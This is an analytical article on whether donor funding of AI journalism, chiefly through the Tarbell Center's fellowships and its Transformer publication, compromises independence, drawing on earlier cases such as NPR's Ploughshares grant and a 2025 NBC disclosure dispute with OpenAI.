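# Donor-funded AI journalism: concerns about independence and advocacy

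## The concern, and what earlier donor-funded news showed

Donor-funded AI journalism is reporting on artificial intelligence that is paid for by philanthropists rather than readers or advertisers. In the simplest case, a donor who believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic pays the salary of a reporter who covers AI. The reporter works in an ordinary newsroom, answers to its editors and may never meet the donor. The concern is that the money could still change what the public reads.

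Many of these donors are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and work do the most good. Many people in it give priority to existential risks, such as the risk that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Much of the donors' money for journalism passes through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022. Tarbell trains reporters, pays them while they work at host newsrooms, and funds newsrooms to cover AI. Critics say this blurs the line between reporting and advocacy, or tilts coverage toward catastrophe. Tarbell and the host newsrooms answer that editors alone control the work. Both sides could be right, because "influence" can mean several different things.

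### Four ways money could affect coverage

A donor can ask for a story, veto one, or demand changes to a draft. A donor can also earmark a grant for coverage of AI, or only of AI's dangers. Even a donor who never mentions content chooses which applicants and outlets to fund, and if those chosen already share the donor's outlook, coverage can shift through this selection effect without anyone changing their mind. Finally, reporters can censor themselves, going easy on the donor or the donor's other grantees because they hope for another grant.

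The standard defence is a firewall, a rule that funders have no say in the reporting. If people follow it, the rule prevents funders from instructing the newsroom. It does not undo earmarks, which the newsroom accepts before reporting begins, or affect selection, which happens even earlier. It reduces self-censorship only if reporters do not know who is paying, and a reporter whose whole salary comes from one programme usually will know.

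Disclosure means telling readers who paid for a story and how the payer is connected to its subject. It prevents none of the four, but it lets readers take an earmark or a likely selection effect into account when they read the story. Readers get no disclosure about a story that a reporter quietly dropped.

### Why newsrooms take the money

Reporting has lost much of its old funding. US newspaper newsrooms had 56,000 jobs in 2000 and 37,000 in 2014, according to *Funding the News* (Nisbet, Wihbey and colleagues, 2018), a working paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center and Northeastern University. The paper estimates that replacing half of the lost jobs would cost roughly $4.3 billion over six years. *Examining the Journalism Philanthropy Model* (Lincoln, 2025), a review of the research, notes that investigative work was never profitable and that more lucrative kinds of news used to subsidise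 it. Donors now pay for some investigative work, and they free newsrooms from owners who want to maximise profit.

The older, advertising-funded model was not free of outside influence either. In 2016 NPR's head of news, Michael Oreskes, defended public radio by suggesting that advertisers influence commercial broadcasters, according to MPR News' *NPR pushes back against allegation it was influenced in Iran treaty coverage* (2016). Oreskes had an interest in saying so, but scholars of advertising have long said much the same. American readers may even prefer donor funding. Lincoln cites a 2024 survey in which US adults rated foundation-funded journalism considerably more trustworthy than advertising-funded journalism.

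But an advertiser mostly wants to sell things, while a foundation usually pays for news because it wants the news to affect society. A newspaper with hundreds of advertisers could also withstand losing one, whereas most nonprofit newsrooms depended on fewer than ten foundations, according to a 2015 survey by the American Press Institute, a research and training body for the news industry.

### How often donors give instructions

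That survey is still the most complete account of how funders and newsrooms deal with each other. It received replies from 76 funders (63 of which funded news), 94 nonprofit outlets and 146 commercial ones. Of the nonprofits that answered the question, 96 percent said they never showed a funder any content before publication.

In the raw counts in the American Press Institute's *Topline* (2016), 25 of the 63 funders said they never saw content before publication. Another 21 said they did, though 14 of those chose "very rarely". The rest did not know or skipped the question. Nine funders said that grantees sometimes or often made editorial changes after hearing from them. Six had talked with grantees in advance about the problems or conclusions they expected an investigation to find, and ten had not. Instruction from funders therefore seems uncommon but not unknown, and funders report more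 contact than newsrooms do.

The survey also found that 33 of the 63 funders made media grants on issues where they were trying to change policy or public behaviour. Only one had a set of written rules about its own part in content decisions, and six required their grantees to have rules of some kind. These figures are self-reported, and the institute calls its sample unrepresentative. The Knight and Gates foundations, both large funders of news, paid for the study.

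*For Nonprofit Newsrooms, Ethical Funding Is Essential*, by Julie Gerstein and Margaret Sullivan in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), reports the results of a 2023 survey that NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, conducted with two partners. About half of 293 nonprofit newsrooms had written guidelines on what money to accept, up from 37 percent in 2015, and 68 percent had a written policy on disclosing funders. Disclosure policies were much less common at commercial newsrooms. Of 138 that had taken grants, 72 percent had none.

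*Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), by Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright, drew on 74 interviews with foundations that pay for international nonprofit news and with the journalists they support. It also found that these foundations generally did not try to influence content directly. In an article on the same research published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, one editor said this was out of self-interest, because funders want credible journalism and nobody believes paid content. The wider literature is more divided. Lincoln cites studies with apparent cases of funders pressing grantees to cover a story or leave it alone, and others in which journalists successfully resisted.

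### Earmarks and the choice of whom to fund

Even if few donors dictate to newsrooms, what they pay for could still matter. *The New Advertisers* (Ferrucci and Nelson, 2019) drew on interviews with 37 journalists at 30 US nonprofit newsrooms, held between 2015 and 2018, and with seven employees of five foundations. The journalists complained mostly about tools and chores. Foundations had paid for virtual reality, then for audience-engagement software, and they expected grantees to attend conferences and describe how well the work was going. One reporter recalled learning that when someone paid for something, "we did it no matter what".

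Ferrucci and Nelson conclude that foundations arguably have more control over how news gets made than advertisers ever did. Nieman Lab's *Foundation grants have strings attached* (2020) calls the comparison exaggerated, since newsrooms chose to apply for the grants and some of the complaints looked like ordinary disagreement with management. It also quotes Ferrucci and Nelson as saying that the funding did not push journalists toward or away from specific topics.

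That finding offers little reassurance about AI journalism, because the foundation staff in the study came from journalism donors such as the Knight Foundation, whose cause is the news industry itself. They had no obvious reason to push a topic. The study also records perceptions, and Ferrucci and Nelson say that it does not generalise. Scott, Bunce and Wright studied funders with causes outside journalism, including the Gates, Rockefeller and Ford foundations. They found that foundation money encouraged longer pieces, outside the daily news agenda, on subjects that broadly matched the priorities of the most active foundations.

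The Shorenstein paper shows how few donors make these choices. Nisbet, Wihbey and colleagues sorted 32,422 grants, worth $1.8 billion, that 6,568 foundations made to US journalism and media between 2010 and 2015. National news nonprofits received about $216 million of this. Twenty-five outlets took 81 percent of that sum, and 25 foundations supplied nearly 70 percent of it. Among national outlets devoted to a single subject, half of the money went to those covering the environment and energy. Some interviewees blamed "pack philanthropy", in which donors follow one another, while others said the best outlets had won the funding. The grant data cannot settle which explanation is right, and they do not cover what the outlets published. They do establish that a couple of dozen funders can decide which specialist beats exist. *Philanthropy-supported journalism in Europe* (2025), which covers donations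 from 2009 to 2024, found that US foundations were also dominant in funding journalism in Spain and the United Kingdom.

### When the donor is also the story

Self-censorship is the hardest of the four to detect, and the best-known attempt to detect it concerns the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. For CJR's *Journalism's Gates keepers* (2020), the journalist Tim Schwab examined nearly 20,000 of the foundation's grants and found that more than $250 million had gone to journalism. NPR alone had received $17.5 million in ten grants since 2000, all earmarked for global health or education, fields in which the foundation works.

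Schwab argues that this money helped to buy favourable coverage. One NPR story on a housing experiment quoted only experts with ties to the foundation, which was helping to fund the project. NPR disclosed its own Gates funding, and the reporter said the funding did not affect the story. Two *New York Times* columnists praised Gates-funded programmes without mentioning that the organisation they had founded received millions from Gates. Robert Fortner, a freelancer who had investigated the foundation, says he now mostly avoids pitching to outlets it funds because the conflict of interest makes "a good-faith pitching process impossible".

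The foundation said editorial independence was a guiding principle of its journalism grants. It "strongly" disputed the implication that respected outlets had compromised their integrity by taking its money.

The earmarks and the missing disclosures are matters of record, but the effect of the funding on coverage is much less certain. Schwab found sixteen items about Gates by Africa Check, a fact-checking group with Gates funding, and nearly all of them supported or defended the Gateses or their foundation. But a fact-checker who looks into false rumours about a famous person will mostly side with that person, regardless of funding. Schwab also concedes that outlets with no visible Gates money tend to write favourably about the foundation. To isolate the effect of the money, researchers would have to compare funded and unfunded newsrooms on the same subject, or follow one newsroom before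 and after a grant. Lincoln, writing in 2025, found a "dearth" of research on how philanthropy affects news content and was still asking for those comparisons.

### An advocacy funder: NPR and the Iran deal

The closest precedent for a donor with a cause is the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works to control and eventually abolish nuclear weapons. In 2015 it gave NPR $100,000 for national security reporting that emphasised, among other themes, "Iran's nuclear program". At the same time, it was leading and funding a coalition that campaigned for the Obama administration's nuclear deal with Iran. The Associated Press reported the grant in May 2016, after a White House adviser had named Ploughshares as one of the outside groups that helped sell the deal.

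Within days, NPR (2016) published an inquiry by its ombudsman, Elizabeth Jensen. Her office examined 254 on-air stories about the deal since January 2015. It classed 118 as neutral; the other 136 contained 160 voices in favour and 102 against. Jensen was surprised by the number in favour, but she found opponents in Congress well represented and no evidence that a funder had told anyone what to report. "There was no pay for play," she wrote. Ploughshares Fund also denied any influence on content in *Setting the Record Straight*. The tally can't show whether the grant affected coverage, because nobody ran the same count on a broadcaster without it.

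Jensen was more troubled by the experts. Many of the analysts who spoke for the deal on NPR worked for organisations that Ploughshares funded or had brought into its coalition, and listeners were not told. In March 2015 NPR also interviewed the president of Ploughshares without mentioning the grant. Jensen wrote that the coalition was so large that reporters could hardly have covered the story without talking to its members. A donor could therefore influence coverage by funding a reporter's sources, without funding the newsroom. An AI-safety donor (one that gives money to reduce harm from advanced AI) would raise the same difficulty if it paid both a reporter and many of that reporter's likely sources.

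NPR's firewall made disclosure harder. NPR normally keeps details about funders from reporters and their immediate supervisors so that they feel no pressure, but a producer who does not know about a grant cannot disclose it. Oreskes observed that, on one view, the firewall had worked if nobody knew that Ploughshares was paying for Iran coverage. In August 2015, NPR reported on the lobbying over the deal but left out Ploughshares' part in it, which *The New York Times* described nine days later. Ignorance of the grant may explain the omission, but self-censorship would look the same from outside.

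Jensen concluded that the firewall had held, but that NPR should still consider refusing grants with such specific wording on highly controversial issues because the damage to its reputation was too great. New York's public television station WNET had already reached a similar view. It took $3.5 million for a series on the crisis in public pensions from the foundation of John Arnold, a billionaire who had been involved in pension policy, and returned the money less than three months after the first broadcast. PBS, which carried the series, has guidelines that tell producers to avoid even the appearance of funder influence when viewers might suspect it, "whether or not their conclusions are justified".

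The principles that the American Press Institute drew up after its survey are milder. Newsrooms should keep editorial control, allow funders no editorial review before publication, never accept "directed conclusions", and tell the public who paid. They should prefer general support to money for a named topic, and have a process for reviewing topic money, especially where the funder has an interest in related policy. The companion advice to funders, as NASW (2017), the US association of science writers, summarised it, includes not becoming the sole underwriter of a story or series. According to the MacArthur Foundation, which took part, newsroom executives, scholars and funders drafted both sets together. The principles for newsrooms let each newsroom decide whether to accept an earmarked grant from a donor with a policy aim.

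## Tarbell's donors, aims and safeguards since 2022

Everything Tarbell funds concerns AI, and most of its money comes from donors who also fund AI safety work. Under the American Press Institute's principles, each newsroom therefore decides whether to work with Tarbell.

Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022 after taking part in Charity Entrepreneurship, a nonprofit incubator with roots in effective altruism. By 2025 Tarbell's senior staff came from both AI safety and journalism, according to a fundraising appeal the Tarbell Center posted that year on Manifund, a charitable funding website. The operations director, Sawyer Bernath, had run the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports academics. The partnerships director, Leah Harrison, had spent more than two decades at Bloomberg.

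### How the fellowship works

The dispute is mostly about Tarbell's fellowship, a one-year programme for journalists, and for experts in other fields, who want to cover AI. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page gives the timetable for the class that starts in 2027. Applicants take a work test in December and January, then interview with Tarbell. Newsrooms hold their own interviews in February and March. In June those selected begin what Tarbell counts as three months of training, a full-time remote course with a custom curriculum, guest lectures and graded assignments that ends with a week of talks, workshops and networking in person. In September the fellows join a newsroom as reporters for nine months, and some can stay for another year.

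Tarbell pays its fellows' salaries, so the host newsroom gains a reporter at little cost. Fellows receive $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and city, and senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience, receive $115,000 to $135,000. In 2025, early-career fellows received at most $70,000. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

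Once fellows arrive, the newsroom's editors direct them, according to people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge. These people spoke to the news site Semafor for *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), but none would discuss the arrangements on the record.

A donor's outlook could more easily influence fellows before their newsroom placements begin. A newsroom can turn down any candidate, but it chooses among people who have passed Tarbell's test and interview. Tarbell also designs the course and invites the speakers. It advertises "access to leading AI researchers and experts" as a benefit of the fellowship (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open*). New reporters tend to call experts they have already met, so if the speakers came mainly from AI-safety groups, fellows could end up with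 a narrow set of sources even if nobody told them whom to quote. NPR had a similar problem with its experts on the Iran deal. A course that gave equal time to researchers who doubt the catastrophic risks would broaden fellows' sources.

Tarbell has paid for twelve-month extensions, which gives a fellow who wants one a reason to stay on good terms with Tarbell. But the fellow also has to persuade the newsroom to keep them, and most reporters presumably hope for a permanent job there or at a similar outlet. By Tarbell's count in 2025, 42 percent of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others were freelancing, had taken an extension, or had left for what Tarbell called "impactful roles outside of journalism".

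### Where the money comes from

Manifund also runs Trace, a database of AI-safety grants that it compiles from public sources. In November 2026, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* page listed 17 grants worth about $26.0 million since 2022. Five grants from Coefficient Giving made up $23.1 million of this, or 89 percent. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and major AI-safety donor, gave $2.1 million (8 percent), including $807,000 for general support in September 2026. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that help effective altruism grow, gave about $593,000. The other donors listed, including the Future of Life Institute, gave less than $200,000 combined.

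The true total is probably somewhat higher. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* entry lists several donors missing from Manifund's figures, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation and ACX Grants, but not how much they gave. Their gifts would have to be very large to change the fact that Tarbell depends largely on one donor, which is a narrow base even for nonprofit news. If that donor, Coefficient Giving, withdrew, Tarbell would have to find another of the same size or shrink drastically. Its staff know this, so they have a reason to care what Coefficient thinks even if Coefficient never comments on a story.

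Coefficient's reasons for giving are partly on record. In September 2023, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it supported the fellowship through a grant to Training for Good, a nonprofit Crosson had co-founded. It reported the amount as $575,000 and filed the grant under its efforts to enlarge and strengthen "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". The amount later rose to $999,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* entry, which lists the grant under a programme called Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Part of the money let an existing fellow stay longer.

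So at least in 2023, the donor treated training AI reporters as a way to build up the field that works on catastrophic risk. The Knight Foundation, by contrast, pays for journalism because it wants journalism to survive. The 2023 grant also covered Training for Good's general running costs, which may explain some of the wording, and it is small compared with what Coefficient has given since. The grant is evidence of what the donor hoped for, but it doesn't show whether the fellows' stories fulfilled that hope.

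### The donors' shares in Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, was one of the first investors in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude and competes with OpenAI. He also served as a non-voting observer on its board. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, the *New York Times* expected his investment to be worth billions, according to an article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Anthropic debuted at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, so he would also have gained enormously if he kept his shares.

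A donor's financial interest could bias coverage in a different direction from the donor's beliefs. Moskovitz has said publicly that he worries Anthropic, and AI in general, is advancing too quickly for society to control. Stories that led governments to slow the whole industry would fit that belief but might well reduce the value of his shares. Stories that damaged OpenAI but not Anthropic would help his investment. One could therefore look for the money's influence by comparing how fellows treat Anthropic with how they treat its rivals. The amount of coverage that AI risk gets would be a poor guide. Tani writes that some of the fellows' work has criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is mildly reassuring, but he gives no count.

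Giving the shares to charity would not entirely remove the problem. Moskovitz would no longer profit personally, but a higher share price would still mean more money for the causes he supports, which include Tarbell.

### What Tarbell told donors

In its 2025 appeal on Manifund, Tarbell sought a further $6.4 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives, offered to match the first $200,000 in donations. Tarbell planned to increase its fellows from 16 to 20 a year, double its reporting grants to $800,000 a year, and spend $500,000 on a trial of direct grants to newsrooms. It hoped to have supported 10,000 stories by 2030. In October 2026 it announced a $10 million fund for direct grants to newsrooms, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026).

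Tarbell told donors that newsrooms would cover AI badly without help, mostly for financial reasons. Investigations cost too much, it said, and small staffs chase product launches while neglecting technical research and Chinese policy. It also cited journalists' scepticism that transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) could arrive within 20 years or pose risks to society as a whole. It said this was largely because "few journalists have deeply engaged with evidence for potential AI risks". Tarbell wanted reporting on AI to have "at least the urgency of other societal-scale challenges such as climate change", and every major newsroom to have a dedicated team with a deep understanding of these risks.

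One can read this as a plan to change what reporters believe. Tarbell lists their doubts alongside budget cuts as an obstacle to good coverage, and seems to expect the doubts to fade once reporters study the evidence. It has also decided how urgent the subject is before the reporters have done their work. The comparison with climate change is awkward because climate reporters can rely on a broad scientific consensus, while Tarbell itself acknowledges "much debate" about whether AI could cause human extinction.

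On the more charitable reading, Tarbell simply wants reporters to know more. The evidence it mentions covers alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), measurements of what AI can do, and the causes of AI progress. An AI reporter should understand all of that, whatever they conclude from it, just as a medical reporter should be able to read a clinical trial. Much of the appeal also has little to do with beliefs about catastrophe. Tarbell wanted reporters to check whether AI companies keep their voluntary safety commitments and to expose how they lobby. It listed among its achievements an *MIT Technology Review* project on AI's energy use and an investigation of the arms company Anduril's ambitions in the UK.

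The two plans would differ little in practice until a fellow studied the evidence carefully and decided that the risks were exaggerated. Tarbell's public promises imply that it would count this fellow as a success. It tells prospective staff and volunteers, in Idealist's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* profile, that it supports "a wide range of perspectives" and that journalists follow their own investigations, "not our preferences". The donor appeal contains no such assurance. Nothing in the appeal's list of achievements is obviously the work of a sceptic, though a few titles are little evidence of what the reporters think.

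Tarbell worded the same fundraiser differently for the general public. Its page on the donation site Every.org, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, leaves out the passage about sceptical journalists. The page allows that the companies' talk of human-level AI "may simply be marketing hype", and its account of the risks starts with deepfake nudes, biased algorithms and scams and ends with extinction. Charities routinely adjust their appeals to the audience, and anyone could read both versions. Still, the Manifund text is better evidence of how Tarbell explained itself to people already worried about AI. So is a recruitment post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, which told readers that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". That comes closer to describing advocacy than anything in the appeal, although reporting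 on a bill draws attention to it even when the reporter has no opinion about it.

The comments under the appeal give some idea of what small donors thought they were paying for. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI-safety researcher whom several fellows had interviewed, recommended a $10,000 donation from a budget Manifund had given him to distribute. He wrote that the fellows were often less experienced than their senior colleagues but asked better questions and made far fewer factual errors than the journalists he usually dealt with. He said the fellows had read the paper beforehand and pressed him on its limitations. He stressed that by "better" he did not mean they shared his opinions.

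This testimony is useful evidence of accuracy, since a researcher can easily tell whether a reporter has described the research correctly. It is less useful as evidence of balance, because Hobbhahn belongs to the field whose influence worries the critics. Similar praise from a researcher who thinks AI risk is overblown would be stronger evidence. The donation also meant that one of the fellows' sources was helping to fund their programme, though $10,000 is a tiny share of Tarbell's income.

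Nick Saraev, who makes YouTube videos about AI and gave $1,000, had a more openly persuasive aim. He valued the public's understanding of AI safety and had seen how "publicly validating concepts like misalignment" could make people more concerned. Marcus Abramovitch, who gave $7,500, liked the reporters but worried that Tarbell wanted to grow too fast and had not been very cost-effective. He also disliked its efforts to raise money from sources other than Open Philanthropy. Those efforts suggest that Tarbell was trying to become less dependent on its main donor.

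### What the safeguards cover

Tarbell promises a firewall between itself and its donors, and another between itself and the newsrooms. Crosson told the Washington Examiner that Tarbell has "strict editorial independence from all funders and donors", and told Tani that it "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications, also said that Coefficient had no involvement in coverage decisions.

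These promises are normal for the field. The *Fundraising Guidelines* of Report for America, which places reporters in local newsrooms, also leave full editorial control with the host. The *Policies* of The Examination, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, include a firewall between news decisions and sources of revenue. Of Tarbell's two firewalls, the one between Tarbell and the newsrooms is probably stronger, because outside editors can enforce it by cutting a paragraph, dropping a story or ending the placement. Semafor once took a Tarbell fellow and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Nobody outside Tarbell and its donors has comparable power to enforce the firewall between them, so the public has to take their word for it.

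Both promises concern editorial decisions. Tarbell has a separate rule for choosing fellows. It judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", which forbids it to reject someone for being a sceptic. But somebody has to decide what counts as understanding AI. If Tarbell's staff believe that people who know the evidence usually take the risks seriously, as the Manifund appeal suggests, they could in good faith mark a sceptic down for understanding too little. The call for applicants on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for people who were "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", and people who consider transformative AI a fantasy are unlikely to apply. Figures on how many sceptics apply and how many get in would help show whether the selection process favours people who take the risks seriously.

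Tarbell also refuses anonymous gifts above $10,000. Many nonprofit newsrooms set a lower limit. The Long Beach Post's *Transparency portal* and the New Pine Plains Herald's *Donor transparency policy* use the same standard wording to say they name everyone who gives $5,000 or more a year. Others have higher thresholds. The Marshall Project, which covers criminal justice, lists donors who gave at least $10,000, and Poynter, a journalism institute, considers gifts of $50,000 or more significant enough to disclose.

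The exact threshold hardly matters for Tarbell, since nearly all of its known money comes from three funders that it names. But Tarbell gives some amounts only in broad bands, such as $100,000 to $1 million, so readers have to look elsewhere to learn how dominant Coefficient is. The two local papers also turn down donors whom their boards judge to have a conflict of interest with their work. That rule would be much harder for Tarbell to adopt, because its largest donor funds AI-safety groups and draws on the fortune of an early investor in Anthropic.

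Naming donors on a website does little to inform someone reading a fellow's story in *Time* or the *Guardian*. As the publisher, the host newsroom decides what appears alongside the story.

In September 2026 Tarbell returned all $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, including Hobbhahn's $10,000, and said it would no longer accept funds through the site. It objected to Manifund's decision to hire Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The refusal shows that Tarbell will give up some money to protect its reputation. But the sum was about 0.1% of its recorded funding, and Tarbell was objecting to the intermediary, so this was a much easier decision than turning down Coefficient Giving would be.

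### Transformer

Tarbell also founded its own publication, *Transformer*, which covers transformative AI for people in government and industry. It grew out of a 2024 Tarbell residency held by Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at *The Economist*, who became *Transformer*'s editor. By the time of the Manifund appeal, it had more than 6,000 subscribers, and Tarbell wanted to reach 40,000 with a team of five. In July 2026, the Civic Tech Field Guide still listed it as a Tarbell project.

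The firewall between Tarbell and the newsroom has to work differently at Transformer, because Tarbell is the publisher and no outside news organisation employs the editor. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, last updated in September 2025, says that staff keep their editorial independence from Tarbell and speak only for themselves, and that funders neither choose nor review stories. This resembles the promise a newspaper's owner makes to its editor. It may hold, but a fellow at Bloomberg is also protected by working for editors whom Tarbell does not pay.

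*Transformer* is more open about its outlook than any host newsroom could be. Its staff state as a core view that there is a "non-negligible" chance that society is close to developing transformative AI, and a chance that the technology could pose large risks. They cover AI "through that lens", but say they don't know how likely any of this is and want to publish a range of opinions. They also tell readers that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder.

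The publication's conflict-of-interest rules bar staff from owning shares in companies they cover or in AI-focused funds, and from accepting gifts worth more than about $50. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company cannot cover that company directly, but staff do not have to disclose friendships.

The rules on funders are narrower. *Transformer* promises to disclose the relationship when it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. As written, the promise does not cover interviews with researchers at other organisations that Coefficient funds, the same gap that troubled NPR's ombudsman in the coverage of Iran. The promise also does not clearly cover Anthropic. *Transformer* bars its reporters from owning Anthropic shares, but its rules do not require them to mention Moskovitz's investment in the company when they write about it.

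## The NBC disclosure and the dispute over coverage, late 2025

Newsrooms that host Tarbell fellows follow their own disclosure rules, not Transformer's. In October 2025 one of them, NBC News, published a fellow's story about a dispute involving a Tarbell donor. It told readers about the connection only after OpenAI, the company criticized in the story, complained.

### The article and the complaint

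During its legal battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) on nonprofits that had criticised it. On 10 October, Fortune (2025) reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees, had accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext for intimidation. Calvin said the company had tried to undermine SB 53, a California bill on transparency at AI companies, while it was still under debate. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, also received a subpoena. Johnston later said that OpenAI had asked about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor the group had spoken to.

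NBC's story reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, according to a later summary by Futurism. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow who had joined NBC in September. The critics in the story included the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the risks of AI and has given money to Tarbell.

On 7 December, Tani reported that NBC had quietly added a disclosure to the article after OpenAI complained privately to the network that Tarbell had paid the reporter and that the institute was one of Tarbell's funders. According to the Washington Examiner's paraphrase, the disclosure stated that Tarbell pays the fellow's salary and gets part of its funding from the institute. Tani wrote that OpenAI was frustrated by who had paid for the reporting, not by the reporting itself. The company declined to comment to Semafor.

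OpenAI's complaint about the disclosure had merit, but it gives no reason to doubt the story's facts, and anyone who received a subpoena could show it to a reporter. The dispute was also plainly newsworthy without a donor's help, since Fortune had covered Encode's side of it. Fortune is an imperfect comparison, though, because by October 2026 the Tarbell Center listed it as a partner newsroom. If the institute's money affected the story, the effect would more likely show in details such as how much space the story gave the institute compared with the other groups, or how fully it explained OpenAI's reasons for the subpoenas.

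### How close the connection was

The Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025), a grant page from February, gives the amount as $150,000. The institute earmarked the money for Tarbell Grants, which pay established journalists for individual reporting projects and are separate from the fellowship. If Tarbell spent the money as intended, none of it went to the NBC reporter. NBC's disclosure was accurate as paraphrased, but it could easily lead readers to think the institute had helped pay the reporter's salary.

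The grant was also small, about 0.6 percent of the funding Manifund had recorded for Tarbell by November 2026. That total includes money that arrived after the NBC story, so the institute's share was higher at the time, but still minor compared with Coefficient Giving's.

The earmark weakens the link but doesn't eliminate it, because money for one programme can free money for another. Tarbell planned to give out $350,000 in reporting grants in 2025, according to its Every.org appeal. If it would have spent that much without the institute's $150,000, the grant freed the same amount of unrestricted money for other uses, enough to pay two early-career fellows at the 2025 maximum of $70,000 each. If Tarbell would instead have given out $150,000 less in reporting grants, the fellowship gained nothing. Tarbell's accounts are not enough to determine which case is closer to the truth.

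In both cases Tarbell had some reason to want the institute's goodwill. The reporter, who answered to NBC's editors, had much less.

A second connection may matter more. The Washington Examiner reports that the institute received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), but gives no amount. So Tarbell's main donor had also funded one of the groups in the story. A disclosure that names only the institute omits this connection, and NPR omitted a similar one with its experts on the Iran deal.

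NBC should have disclosed the connection from the start, whether or not it was important. A sentence about it would have done the story little harm if the connection was trivial, but if it was serious, the story's first readers needed to know, and most of them will never have seen the later version. By waiting until OpenAI complained, NBC also made an ordinary disclosure look like an admission and gave the company something to criticise other than the facts.

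NBC could understandably have missed the connection, because the institute paid Tarbell, which in turn paid the fellow working at NBC. But the problem was much easier to solve than NPR's had been, because an editor could compare the funders listed on Tarbell's website with the organisations in a fellow's story before publishing it. *Transformer*'s rule would have required a disclosure about the institute in the first version.

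### The replies

Crosson told Tani it was "telling" that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Crosson also repeated Tarbell's promise of a firewall and said that investigating powerful AI companies is exactly what journalists should be doing. This is a good answer to anyone who says the story was wrong, but it doesn't address the complaint about disclosure, because an accurate story can still leave out something readers should know about its funding.

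Naina Bajekal, speaking for Coefficient Giving, said there was "every reason to believe" that Tarbell and its host newsrooms followed standards that lead to fair and balanced journalism. Bajekal also described the funder's outlook as a "common-sense view" that AI could accelerate science and economic growth but also pose unprecedented risks. Hardly anyone at OpenAI would object to that description, which is much vaguer than what Coefficient wrote about catastrophic risk in its 2023 grant record.

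People at NBC and other host newsrooms would speak only anonymously. An unnamed executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell said OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". None of the replies in Semafor's report explains why NBC left out the disclosure. Newsrooms that consider the arrangement proper could have defended it on the record, and their reluctance made it look worse than it probably was.

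The people involved know one another, which is part of the difficulty. Bajekal is a former executive editor of *Time*, which has had four Tarbell fellows. A leading expert on ethics in nonprofit media declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations in the dispute.

Tani places the complaint in a wider contest between accelerationists, who want AI developed quickly with few legal limits, and people who want stronger safeguards. OpenAI had hired experienced political staff from both parties. Open Philanthropy, unhappy with a series of critical Politico articles, had brought in its own political communications staff and changed its name. One of those articles, from 2023, was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" and which paid for fellows working on AI in Senate Democrats' offices. Tarbell seemed to critics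 to be applying the same method to newsrooms.

Tani also notes that the Washington Examiner's article on Tarbell appeared around the time Semafor began asking questions. The timing raises the possibility of a coordinated effort, but Tani offers no evidence that OpenAI or its allies prompted the article. Even if they did, the article's claims would still need checking on their merits.

### Whether editors should think twice

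Tani thinks editors "may want to think twice" before taking in reporters paid by an outside group with an ideological point of view. The argument depends on how the arrangement looks when trust in the media is at a record low. Tani doesn't accuse any fellow of slanting a story, and concedes that fellows have produced interesting work and "legitimately newsworthy scoops", some of them positive about AI. Tani also says OpenAI deserves strong scrutiny, and discloses that Semafor briefly hosted a fellow, without explaining why that arrangement ended.

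NPR's ombudsman made much the same argument about the Ploughshares grant in 2016. It is reasonable, though it depends on how readers react. Americans may trust foundation-funded journalism in general but feel differently about a funder with a position on the subject being covered. A newsroom could test this by showing some readers a story with the disclosure and others the same story without it.

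Whether Tarbell itself has an ideological point of view is also debatable. Manifund's grants database lists it under both "AI governance, policy, and advocacy" and AI-safety field-building. These labels reflect how people who track AI-safety money see Tarbell, but they are little evidence of what a fellow at Bloomberg writes. Many newsrooms were evidently not deterred, and by October 2026 Tarbell's partners included CBS News, CNBC, USA Today and NPR itself.

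In a short commentary on Semafor's report, the Canadian blogger Stephen Downes makes a stronger objection, that Tarbell "has already exercised its influence" by choosing the fellows, so a firewall around their later work comes too late. The replies from Crosson and Bajekal do not rule out this selection effect, and the host newsrooms' own interviews limit it only partly.

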